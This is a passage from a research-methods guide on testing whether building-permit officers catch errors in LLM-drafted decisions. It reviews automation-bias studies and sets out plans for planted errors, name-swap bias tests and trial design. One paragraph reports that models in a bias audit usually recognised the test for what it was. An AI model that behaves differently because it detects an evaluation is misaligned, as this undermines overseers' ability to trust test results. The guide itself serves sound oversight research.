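One experiment found no effect of interruptions or complexity. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of requested medicines included one that was dangerous for the patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients, no alerts for three, and wrong alerts for three, missing the dangerous medicine and warning against a safe one. The simple cases contained six pieces of information, and the complex ones seventeen. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted the students with a dose calculation. The table shows how often the students missed the dangerous medicine.

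| Type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |

The difference between the columns is large, while the difference between the rows is small and not statistically significant. Students also withheld the safe medicine in 64% of cases after a false warning, compared with 7% without alerts, even though their instructions were to double-check every alert and a reliable drug reference was one click away.

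This is good evidence that over-reliance doesn't require a stressful environment, but weaker evidence that stress is harmless. The interruption came only while a student was looking something up in the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues excluded cases in which it never came, so the comparison left out students who hadn't looked anything up. One interruption per patient is also much milder than a day of phone calls.

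Findings on task complexity also conflict in Goddard's review. Several studies link harder tasks to more reliance, but in one of them people did better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. A permit officer might likewise read a draft for a care home line by line but sign one for a garage after a glance. A user study should therefore include simple and complicated files in roughly the proportions the office receives. A set of only interesting cases could leave out the simple files that officers may check least carefully.

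### Access to the whole file

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on official records. The software also marks the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close one of these.

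For more than a year, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one it should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to find out whether the screeners noticed. When a case was marked as a mandatory investigation, screeners sent it for investigation 66% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time when the fault had caused the mark. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. These decisions seem to have been right, because after investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

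The screeners did less well when the score was too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. A score counted as faulty if it differed from what the model should have shown, whether or not it was right about the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that two working conditions helped. The screeners could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The score also came without reasons, so a screener who wanted to know why a family scored 14 had to look in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that a convenient extract of the data might have discouraged the screeners from checking the records. A draft permit contains such an extract.

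The study should therefore give officers the complete file, including the forty irrelevant pages, in the system they normally use. A folder with only the application form and one site plan would make the 2.4-metre setback much easier to find. An artificial setup can also make officers perform worse than they normally would, as may have happened with the CalFresh caseworkers, who couldn't look up the rules.

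Officials' earlier training is harder to reproduce. Today's permit officers learned to read a file without an LLM's draft, but those who join after deployment may never do so. A study with current staff can't show how well their successors will check the drafts, which is one reason to repeat it later.

### Accountability for the outcome

The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable for a decision makes them check it more carefully. Goddard's review includes two studies, one of them by Skitka and colleagues, in which holding participants accountable made them more vigilant. In a third, with pilots, the same kind of intervention had no effect, although pilots who *felt* accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* similarly reports that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to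 verify it. But careful people may simply be the ones who feel accountable, in which case telling officials that they are accountable would change little.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify combat targets. Those with a decision aid that was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those with one that was right 80%, but this gap disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

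Accountability can also increase reliance. Goddard describes an experiment in which 118 auditors relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, even as they became less confident in their own judgment, apparently because they were thinking about which decision would be easiest to defend. A permit officer may similarly feel safer signing a bad draft than departing from it, because they could then blame the system's recommendation for the mistake. The effect of accountability depends on whether officers have to answer for the accuracy of the decision or for having gone against the tool.

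Reproducing the accountability officers face at work conflicts with the promise that study results will play no part in appraisals. The promise is necessary, but it removes a pressure that exists at work, and the researchers' presence adds a new one. The authority can keep some of the normal accountability by having officers put their name on each decision as usual. If the office normally reviews a sample of permits, an outside expert could do the same in the study and ask officers to explain a few decisions in private. If the office never reviews granted permits, the study shouldn't either, because a review would make officers more careful than they will be after deployment.

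### The second signature

A superior who signs off on a decision may not catch what the first official missed, though many offices rely on this check. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

Suppose officers miss 30% of wrong drafts and the head of section catches half of those, so 15% get through. If the head signs without checking, assuming the officer has read everything, the figure stays at 30%. It could rise further if officers take less care because they expect the head to check. The study should therefore include the people who countersign, give them their usual workload, and count the errors before and after they sign.

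The rule about when a superior has to sign can also affect reliance. In Allegheny County, screeners needed approval to reject the software's mandatory label but not to follow it. They still rejected about a third of these labels, though perhaps fewer than they would have without the rule. If a permit office requires a second signature only for refusals, an officer can approve a drafted permit alone but has to persuade a superior to refuse it. A study that leaves out this step makes rejecting a drafted permit easier than it is at work.

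### What the employer wants

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023. In it, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked without AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

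The professionals followed both AIs about equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against them. An authority therefore can't conclude that a tool has no influence just because its officers are sceptical of it.

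Gaudeul and colleagues then invited 13 volunteers to interviews and workshops. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. This is weak evidence because it comes from a few volunteers describing their own behaviour. The main experiment can't confirm it, since participants played for a few euros and had no boss. The finding is still plausible, and a building authority could easily face the same problem. If the mayor has promised 500 new homes by spring, officers will probably be more suspicious of a drafted refusal than of a drafted permit.

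Participants should therefore get the same targets and messages from management as they will get after deployment. Officers invited to "help us find the mistakes" are given a different priority from those who receive a memo about the backlog. How the authority introduces the tool may matter too. Adensamer and colleagues cite earlier work in which staff with little say accepted a system's decisions without question, while others avoided such systems when they could. Officers who know they can reject the tool after the trial may be more critical than those who have to keep using it.

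### A tool that is usually right

Experiments support Pesch's worry about tools that are nearly always right. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering the red zone. Half had an automated aid that told them when something happened and what to do, but it failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%.

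The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid wasn't. They even underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Knowing that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people look for them. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events (89 of 100, compared with 84), so an average score would have hidden the new errors.

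*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more recent example from breast cancer screening. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. It also says that fluent text from generative models could plausibly make automation bias worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

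A study of recruiters also gives some support to Gadala's point that a less reliable tool can keep people alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. This is another reason to expect *d*, the share of wrong drafts that officials catch, to fall as models improve. It would still be odd to make a permit tool worse on purpose, since the wrong drafts would reach real applicants.

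Time spent with the tool may add to this. Goddard cites one study in which people with more experience of a specific system monitored it less well. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch a usually reliable system's errors when they have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. An authority that tests its officers only when they are rested and in their first week with the tool would miss these effects.

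### When wrong drafts are rare

Suppose the authority's tool gets 2% of drafts wrong. An officer who handles 200 files a year sees about four wrong drafts and may not notice all of them. In a study where every third draft is wrong, the same officer soon finds a mistake and reads the remaining drafts with suspicion. If officers catch 70% of the errors in the study but only 30% in their normal work, an authority with 2,000 applications a year would expect 12 of its 40 wrong drafts to lead to wrong decisions, but the actual number would be 28.

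Frequent errors don't always make people vigilant, however. In Lyell and colleagues' study, the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them, and the students still missed most of the dangerous medicines. People become suspicious only if they notice the errors. A high error rate in a test is therefore most misleading when the errors are easy to spot, because noticing one makes the officer more alert to the next.

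Copying the real error rate would solve the problem but needs a very large study. If a share *e* of drafts is wrong, the chance that an officer sees no wrong draft among *n* files is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *e* = 2% and 30 files, this is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. More than half of the officers would finish the study without seeing an error, and 20 officers would see only 12 wrong drafts in total.

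The authority has cheaper ways to find out whether officers miss more errors when errors are rare. It can start with a long run of correct drafts, spread over several weeks if possible, and put most of the errors near the end. It can also compare two error rates. Suppose ten officers each check 60 files with 20 wrong drafts, and ten others each check 60 files with three. The first group then sees 200 wrong drafts in total and the second sees 30. If the first group catches 70% of them and the second 40%, the authority can't rely on the higher figure. The share caught in real work may be below 40%, since three in 60 is 5%, more than twice the real error rate of 2%.

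Officers shouldn't know the error rate in advance or hear more warnings than they will at work. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues that Goddard reviews, people who experienced rare system failures during training became less complacent. Practice files with deliberate errors may have the same effect. That is fine if every future user will get this training, but otherwise the participants will be better prepared than their colleagues.

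### Setting up the desk

Before the study, the authority can spend two weeks recording how many files officers handle, how long they spend on each, which documents they open and how often the phone rings. It can use these records to decide what to reproduce in the test and to help spot when the test has become too comfortable compared with normal work.

| Condition at the office | How to reproduce it | Sign that this has failed |
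|---|---|---|
| Workload | The daily number of files planned for after deployment, with one deadline for the pile | Officers finish hours early |
| Interruptions | Calls and questions at the recorded rate, at the usual desk | Officers read nearly every file in one sitting |
| Full file | All documents, in the usual filing system | Officers open far more plans than they normally do |
| Countersignature | The usual superior, with the usual pile | The superior rereads every file |
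| Accountability | Names on decisions, and only the usual reviews | Officers write long justifications for routine permits |
| Management's priorities | The real targets and memos | Officers say that their task is to find errors |
| Reliable tool | A long run of correct drafts before most of the errors | Officers ask where the next mistake is |

None of these signs is conclusive. Officers may open more plans because the drafts link to them, which would be a real benefit of the tool. The unaided group helps to check this, because if those officers also open more plans than usual, the links can't be the reason.

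An authority with little money should at least reproduce the workload and the case file accurately, since both mainly require using what the office already has. It will probably have to make errors more frequent in the study than they would be in real use, so it should treat the measured *d* as an optimistic estimate and ask whether the tool would still be acceptable if officers caught only half as many errors.

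## Preparing case files, correct answers and deliberate errors

English district authorities granted 88% of the planning applications they decided between April and June 2026, according to official figures quoted in Urbanist Architecture's *Why planning permission feels unpredictable*. At that rate, an authority that picks 50 closed applications at random for its study would get only about six refusals. It might also get no applications for care homes.

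### Choosing closed files

It's better to start with a random sample, which preserves the office's usual mix of simple and complicated files, and then add files from groups that are too small. The authority can identify these groups by sorting its closed files by building type, zone, size and outcome. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), a study of how US Supreme Court opinions interpret statutes, used a similar design. Half of its paragraphs came from a random sample, and the other half contained words typical of the two styles of reasoning the researchers wanted to find.

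The averages should be weighted so that the extra files don't distort them. Suppose the authority adds ten refusals to the six in its random sample. The 16 refusals should together count as six files, so each gets a weight of 6/16, or 0.375, while each permit keeps a weight of 1.

Some cases, such as a nursery with a single escape route, are so rare that the office may not have seen one for years. Experts can take these from older files or write them from scratch. The authority should report the results for such cases separately, because they would have almost no effect on any average even though one mistake could kill people.

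If the study uses closed files, the authority has to remove the old decision from both the file and the tool's document search, because the LLM could otherwise copy it. No officer should get a file they decided themselves. If the rules have changed since the original decision, the experts, the officers and the tool all need to work from the law as it stood on the same date.

### Why one town's test may not fit the next

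The Canton of Zurich's *AI for building permits* concludes that permit authorities' procedures are "only comparable to a limited extent", even within this one Swiss canton. It comes from the canton's innovation sandbox, which tries out uses of AI with companies and public bodies. Municipalities handle most permits, and local rules and practice affect matters such as parking spaces and green areas. Municipalities also interpret the same requirements differently, for example when a project crosses a building line. Large cities have specialist departments, while small municipalities often depend on outside help.

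Even a solar panel can fall under one of four procedures, depending on the site. If several protective rules apply, the most demanding procedure prevails. The central land register doesn't include every municipal heritage list, so a tool that relies on the register could be wrong in towns whose lists are missing.

A second authority can borrow the first authority's plans and ideas for errors, but it can't assume that the correct answers stay the same. It can check this with little effort by having its own experts decide 20 of the borrowed files. If they reach a different answer on six of them, the first authority's results are a poor guide to how the tool would perform at the second.

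The sandbox project also tested eight LLMs on real plans for an apartment building in the city of Kloten. The team fixed a reference answer to each question in advance and asked every question three times to see whether the answers varied. Across 3,336 tests, the models reliably read distances written on a plan but were inconsistent when they had to work out the distance to a boundary or a road. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, so newer ones may measure better. The Canton of Zurich warns that a single case study supports only limited generalisations. No officials checked the output in these tests.

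### Personal data in old files

A permit file contains names, addresses, ownership details and sometimes angry letters from neighbours. In Zurich, authorities may use personal data only for purposes that arise from the permit procedure, and need special grounds for any other purpose, such as training an AI system. Kloten supplied its files with the applicants' consent. Consent works well for a handful of files, but applicants who were refused may be less willing to give it, and their files are the most important to the study. An authority that wants a larger sample should check whether its own law provides another basis for using the files.

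Replacing names and contact details throughout the file removes much of the privacy risk. The plot of land is harder to disguise, because moving it to an invented street would change the zone and the rules that apply. In many cases the files therefore remain personal data, and they should stay within the authority's own systems.

The same concern came up in *AI-Supported Objection Management in Public Participation* (2026), in which 25 people, mostly from German road and rail authorities, tried an LLM tool for sorting and answering citizens' objections. They repeatedly raised the protection of objectors' names and addresses. The prototype used OpenAI's services, and the researchers recommend an independently hosted model for real use. If the planned hosting isn't safe enough for closed files, the authority has to change it for live use as well as for the study. Live files need the same protection,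 and changing the hosting for the study alone would mean testing a different system from the one officials will use.

### When more than one decision is lawful

The office's original decision may have been wrong. *PermitGPT* (2026), a project that trained models on New York construction permits, tested them on 2,833 records with answers derived from existing data by fixed rules and spot checks. This is a practical way to test a model on thousands of cases, but a user study that took its answers from old decisions would mark officials correct for repeating the office's mistakes.

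Two experts from outside the office should instead decide each file independently, without seeing the LLM's draft. They will disagree more often than the authority expects. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions applied a particular article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 items. Since chance alone would produce agreement on about half, Cohen's kappa was only

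(0.666 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

A third expert settled the other 339 items. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) points out that many legal studies use a single annotator or don't report agreement, which hides this kind of disagreement.

A third expert's casting vote can settle a disagreement when one expert has overlooked something, but when the law leaves a choice, it turns a lawful decision into an error. Suppose a roof is half a metre too high and the authority may grant an exception, which one expert would grant and the other would refuse. The third expert should then decide whether either outcome is *unlawful*. If neither is, the reference decision should include both.

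The experts should also record why they disagreed, because the remedy depends on the reason. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several ways of classifying such disagreements, with causes that include real ambiguity, missing information, subjective judgment and carelessness. Someone may need to find a missing page, for example, or rewrite unclear guidance to the experts. When experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends putting the question to a larger group. An authority can drop a file that still has no agreed range of lawful answers, but dropping every difficult file makes the test too easy.

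The reference decision has to state the limits of discretion. Pesch points out that equal treatment requires authorities to decide similar cases consistently, although they may change their practice for good reasons. English courts take a similar view. In *North Wiltshire DC v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1993), the court held that a planning inspector may depart from an earlier decision but must consider the importance of consistency and explain the departure. Estates Gazette describes a later case in which the court quashed a council's permission for a scheme substantially the same as one the council had refused a year before. The council had not explained why the effect on local shops was now acceptable.

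For the roof, the reference decision might look like this:

- Lawful outcomes: refuse, or grant the exception.
- The reasons must mention: the extra half metre, the neighbour's objection about shade, and the exception that the authority granted next door in 2024.
- Unlawful in any case: treating the height limit as if it allowed no exceptions.

Experts then give each final decision one mark for the outcome and another for the reasons. A correct refusal that ignores an exception granted to the neighbouring property gets the mark for the outcome but not the one for the reasons. With only one mark, the authority couldn't tell whether an office was granting unlawful permits or explaining lawful ones badly.

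The markers shouldn't know who made a decision, whether the official had the tool, or whether the draft contained an error. All decisions need the same layout, but the markers may still recognise the LLM's style. The researchers can ask them to guess which decisions began as LLM drafts. If half the decisions did and the markers guess right much more than half the time, the marking wasn't really blind.

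Zurich used another LLM to mark its models' answers. That is reasonable for thousands of short answers if experts check a sample. A study with 20 officers produces few enough decisions for people to mark them all.

### A catalogue of errors

A catalogue of errors helps researchers cover different kinds of mistake. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested whether LLMs notice errors in scientific manuscripts, has a useful format that defines each error and gives the original and altered text. The permit version below uses invented local rules and adds what the official would have to do to notice the mistake.

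| Error | What the file or the law contains | What the draft states | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread measurement | The house is 2.4 m from the boundary, and the minimum is 3 m | "The setback is 3.4 m" | Look at the site plan |
| Repealed rule | Since last year, each flat needs one parking space | Refusal, because each flat needs two | Look up the current rule |
| Omitted objection | On page 31, a neighbour writes that the site plan shows the boundary in the wrong place | Nothing about the letter | Read the whole file |
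| Wrong use of an exemption | Garages may stand on the boundary if nobody lives in them, and this one has a flat upstairs | "The garage is exempt from the setback rule" | Compare the exemption with the floor plans |
| Right outcome, wrong reasons | The house has no second escape route, but its roof height is legal | Refusal, because the roof is too high | Check the reasons even though a refusal is correct |

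The last error is more harmful than it looks. The applicant pays an architect to lower the roof, applies again and is refused again, this time because of the escape route.

The error catalogue should include invented rules as well as repealed ones. Pesch lists rules that don't exist or don't apply among the possible causes of wrong decisions. An officer who searches for an invented section finds nothing and becomes suspicious, whereas a repealed section turns up in every older permit. The catalogue also needs both wrongly refused and wrongly granted permits, or an officer who distrusts every permit will look more careful than they are.

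The omitted objection is probably the hardest to catch. Participants in the German workshops worried that a summary would lose important points, and they expected less benefit from summaries than from the tool's other three functions. This is only their opinion, since the researchers didn't count missed points. In an easier version of the error, the draft claims that no neighbour objected, which gives the officer a statement to check.

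Convincing deliberate errors are difficult to write. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so obvious that the AI models being tested found them too easily. Writing better errors required deleting text as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a paper's main measure was calculated.

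Officials may also notice a deliberate error because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that an LLM had inserted into papers and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them. If a draft gives the setback as 3.4 metres on page one and 2.4 metres on page three, an officer can spot the mistake without opening the site plan. The altered figure therefore has to appear wherever the draft states the setback, unless the tool itself produces such contradictions.

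*FLAWS* (2025), another set of papers with planted errors, required each error to undermine a central claim, fit its context and be detectable from the text alone. The first two rules suit permits well. The third needs changing so that officers have to use the file and the law to detect the error, because an error they can detect from the draft alone tests their proofreading.

### Real mistakes first

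The best source of errors is the tool itself. The wrong drafts from the accuracy test of the frozen system go into the study exactly as the LLM wrote them. Their style and subtlety are realistic, and nobody can object that the researchers made them up.

Suppose the experts check a random sample of 500 drafts and find 40 wrong ones. Twenty omit an objection, but only four rely on a repealed rule. Four are too few to show how often officers catch that mistake, so the researchers insert it into some correct drafts. They do the same with serious errors that the tool didn't make in the sample. If none of the 500 drafts overlooked a missing escape route, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In an authority with 2,000 applications a year, that would be 12 drafts a year.

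Rare errors are now more common in the study than in the office. The researchers correct for this by weighting the results for each type of error by its share of the tool's real errors, just as they weight the results for small groups of officers.

| Error | Share of the 40 real errors | Caught in the study (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted objection | 50% | 30% |
| Misread measurement | 20% | 80% |
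| Wrong use of an exemption | 20% | 40% |
| Repealed rule | 10% | 60% |

The correct estimate is 45%, lower than the last column's plain average of 52.5%, because officers are worst at catching the most common mistake. At 45%, 88 of the 160 wrong drafts a year (8% of 2,000) would lead to wrong decisions, compared with an estimate of 76 using the plain average. Neither figure accounts for officers being less attentive when errors are rare.

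When a study contains both real and inserted errors of the same type, the researchers should compare how often officers catch each. If officers catch 75% of the inserted measurement errors but 45% of the real ones, the inserted errors were too easy to catch, and the researchers should use the lower figure.

The drafts meant to be correct need just as much care, because an officer who catches an unnoticed mistake in one would seem to be rejecting a good draft. When an officer raises an objection the experts didn't expect, the experts should check the file again before marking the decision.

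### Changing only the applicant's name

Some mistakes show up only when files are compared. Pesch proposes giving the LLM the same application twice, with only the applicant's name or address changed. If the LLM drafts a permit for an applicant with a German name and a refusal for one with an Arabic name, the name is the likely reason.

In building permit files, the researchers can change the applicant's home address but not the address of the plot, which legitimately affects the decision because it determines the zone. They also have to change the applicant's name wherever it appears, including on the plans and in the neighbours' letters.

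An LLM can give different answers to the same file, so two different drafts don't prove bias. The researchers should run each version several times, as Zurich did, and then count the files for which the usual outcome changes with the name. Suppose they test 200 files, and the LLM refuses 12 only under the Arabic name and 3 only under the German name. If the name made no difference, each of these 15 files would be equally likely to be refused under either name, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence of bias. Borderline files are the most useful for this test, because the LLM will probably refuse a clear-cut case, such as a house in a nature reserve, whoever applies.

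The authority should use several names for each group, and test names and addresses separately. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, acknowledges that names also signal social class and familiarity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of membership in the same group can change an LLM's behaviour in different ways.

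In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current general-purpose models, asking them to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But Vohra and Ravikiran stress that such a test covers only the format and wording it uses. It can't show that a permit tool that has learned from an office's old refusals is unbiased.

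When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four identical files with different names, the models always declared a tie and, when asked about the purpose, usually recognised a test for bias. The permit tool should therefore receive one file at a time, as it would in normal use. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial differences in their data to check that their analysis could find them. It recovered large differences well but couldn't reliably tell the smallest ones from zero. In one side experiment, Black applicants seemed to be at a clear disadvantage mainly because the groups had different applications. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers compared the groups on the same applications.

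The test also has to cover the official's final decision. Officials would recognise a file they had already seen, so half of them can get each file under one name and half under the other, with every official seeing a mix of names across their files.

If each officer gets the draft that the tool wrote for the name in their file, the final decisions show whether officers correct the tool's bias or pass it on. To find out whether officers add a bias of their own, the researchers give everyone the same draft, such as an unlawful refusal, and change only the applicant's name. If officers overturn the refusal for 70% of the applicants with German names and 50% of those with Arabic names, the tool can't be responsible for the difference. Officers who work without the tool should also get both versions of the file, because the office may already have the same bias without it.

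Officials can still make biased decisions when the draft they are given is unbiased. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment with hiring and banking professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the AI that ignored gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

### Deceiving officials without harming applicants

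A study with inserted errors and changed names involves some deception. The test would be pointless if officers knew which drafts were wrong, and they would probably be unusually careful with foreign names if they knew the study examined discrimination.

Researchers who study discrimination have faced this problem for years. Arnfinn Midtbøen, who investigated hiring in Norway with Jon Rogstad, told Science Norway about the ethical questions they faced, including whether they could set aside consent. Employers in that kind of test don't know they are taking part, but permit officers do, so the authority can ask for much fuller consent. Before the study, it can tell them that the files are closed cases, that researchers have changed some details, that drafts may contain mistakes as they would in normal use, and that it will explain the full purpose afterwards. It can withhold the number of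 errors and the name test. The staff council and an ethics committee should see the complete plan.

This warning may make officers somewhat more alert than they would be at work. It is still better than claiming that all the drafts are genuine, because officers who later discover the lie may not trust the next study or the tool.

Researchers need to explain the deliberate errors quickly, because an officer who has accepted a repealed parking rule might apply it to a real file the next morning. But if the first officers to finish learn where the errors are, they may tell their colleagues. In a study that lasts several weeks, researchers can correct any false rules as soon as each officer finishes and save the rest of the explanation until everyone is done. Officers should then be able to withdraw their data. Researchers should report whether the names in the files affected decisions only for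 the whole group, since a handful of files can't show that one person discriminates.

The study needs closed or invented files in a separate copy of the system that can't send letters or change the register. A deliberate error in a live file could cause someone to lose a house or let someone build an unsafe one, and applicants waiting for a permit haven't agreed to that risk, even if the officials have agreed to be deceived for a few days. Every altered document should carry a hidden mark so that none ends up in the archive or in the tool's document search.

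Experts who review hundreds of closed permit files may find that the authority actually approved a house without a second escape route, and that a family now lives there. The authority should decide before the study who will receive such a finding and how quickly they must act.

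## Designing the trial: comparison groups, measures and sample size

Once an authority has frozen the system, listed the officers and prepared the files, it still has to decide which officer gets which file, whether the officer sees a draft with it, and in what order the files come. These choices determine what the authority can learn from the trial. Some trials of automation bias were well run, but a building authority could not use their results to decide whether to use its tool.

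### What to compare with what

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed six fictional patients with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those given some erroneous suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3–19.7).

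The average covers all six patients, so if the errors affected only the three they concerned, the loss on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

But nobody in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so it shows that doctors do worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but not whether they would have done better with none. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave wrong suggestions to both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that showed how three other LLMs rated each suggestion. Among the 72 physicians, those who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (1.4–13.9). This design suits choosing between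 two versions of a screen, although it can't show which cue helped.

An authority most needs to compare people working with an LLM to people working with conventional resources only. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by randomly assigning 50 physicians to the two groups.

| Comparison | Example | What an authority would learn |
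|---|---|---|
| Tool or no tool | Goh and colleagues | Whether officials decide better or faster with the tool |
| Wrong or correct draft of the same decision | Akhtar and colleagues | How much a wrong draft changes the decision |
| Two versions of the tool | The trial with the traffic light | Which version to deploy |

The building authority can answer the first two questions in one trial if it also gives the files that come with wrong drafts to officers who work without the tool.

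The trial also needs to define "without the tool", because some officers may already paste applications into a chatbot. A comparison with current practice would then compare one AI tool with another. This would fairly test whether the new tool is worth buying, but it would test automation bias poorly because the comparison group may also be following wrong suggestions. The authority should either bar that group from using chatbots or record who used them.

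### Between officials or within them

In a between-officials design, half of the officers use the tool and the other half don't. Those who work without it have never seen its drafts, so they can't have picked up habits from them. The drawback is that officers differ a lot. If 20 officers are randomly split into two groups of ten, there is a 58% chance that at least three of the four most careful ones end up in the same group, which would make the tool look better or worse than it is.

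In a within-officials design, each official decides some files with the tool and others without it, so careful officials improve the results both with and without the tool. The Colorado adjudicators worked this way.

The risk here is carryover: an officer who has read ten drafts that go through the setback, the escape routes and the parking spaces may start to check unaided files in the same order. That would be a benefit of the tool, but it would be counted as part of the officers' unaided performance. Half of the officers should therefore start with the tool and half without it. Carryover can't affect the results from before the switch, so the researchers can treat them as a small between-officials trial and check whether they give a similar answer to the full trial.

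Giving the same person the same file twice, first without the LLM's output and then with it, shows exactly which decisions changed. However, some of the improvement may come from the second look at the file rather than from the LLM. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used this design with 42 physicians and 40 cases, with both rounds on the same day, and lists the lack of a break or a crossover among its limitations. The design also changes the workflow, since a permit officer who has to decide before seeing the draft works differently from one who opens the draft first.

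The best arrangement for most authorities is for each officer to see each file only once, and for each file to go to some officers with a draft and to others without one. The comparison then holds both the officers and the files constant.

### The order of the files

Researchers usually shuffle the files separately for each participant, so that the same file doesn't always come last, when participants are tired. But a complete shuffle also mixes files that have drafts with files that don't, which no office would do. Officers who get a draft for every second file never get used to trusting the tool.

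Blocks, such as two weeks with the tool and two weeks without, are more realistic. But if most of the wrong drafts come near the end of the tool block, an officer who misses the 2.4-metre setback in the last week may have missed it because they were tired. The unaided officers should therefore get the same files at the same point in their block. If they miss the setback just as often, the draft didn't cause the error.

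A computer program should assign the files, because a head of section will be tempted to give the file on a difficult care home to whoever is best at care homes.

### Measuring errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests testing whether the people in charge of oversight detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override them accurately. A permit officer can do one of these without the others, and may, for example, notice that the draft relies on a repealed parking rule but replace it with another wrong rule.

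The researchers therefore need to know whether each draft was wrong, what the official did with it, and whether the final decision agrees with the reference decision. They can calculate the main measures from this information.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Wrong drafts signed | *s* = wrong drafts signed with the error still in them ÷ all wrong drafts |
| Wrong drafts put right | *d* = wrong drafts that became correct decisions ÷ all wrong drafts |
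| Correct drafts spoiled | *u* = correct drafts that became wrong decisions ÷ all correct drafts |
| Omission errors | *o* = omissions that officials failed to notice ÷ all omissions in the drafts |
| Automation bias | *s* − *b*, where *b* is the share of unaided decisions on the same files that contain the same mistake |

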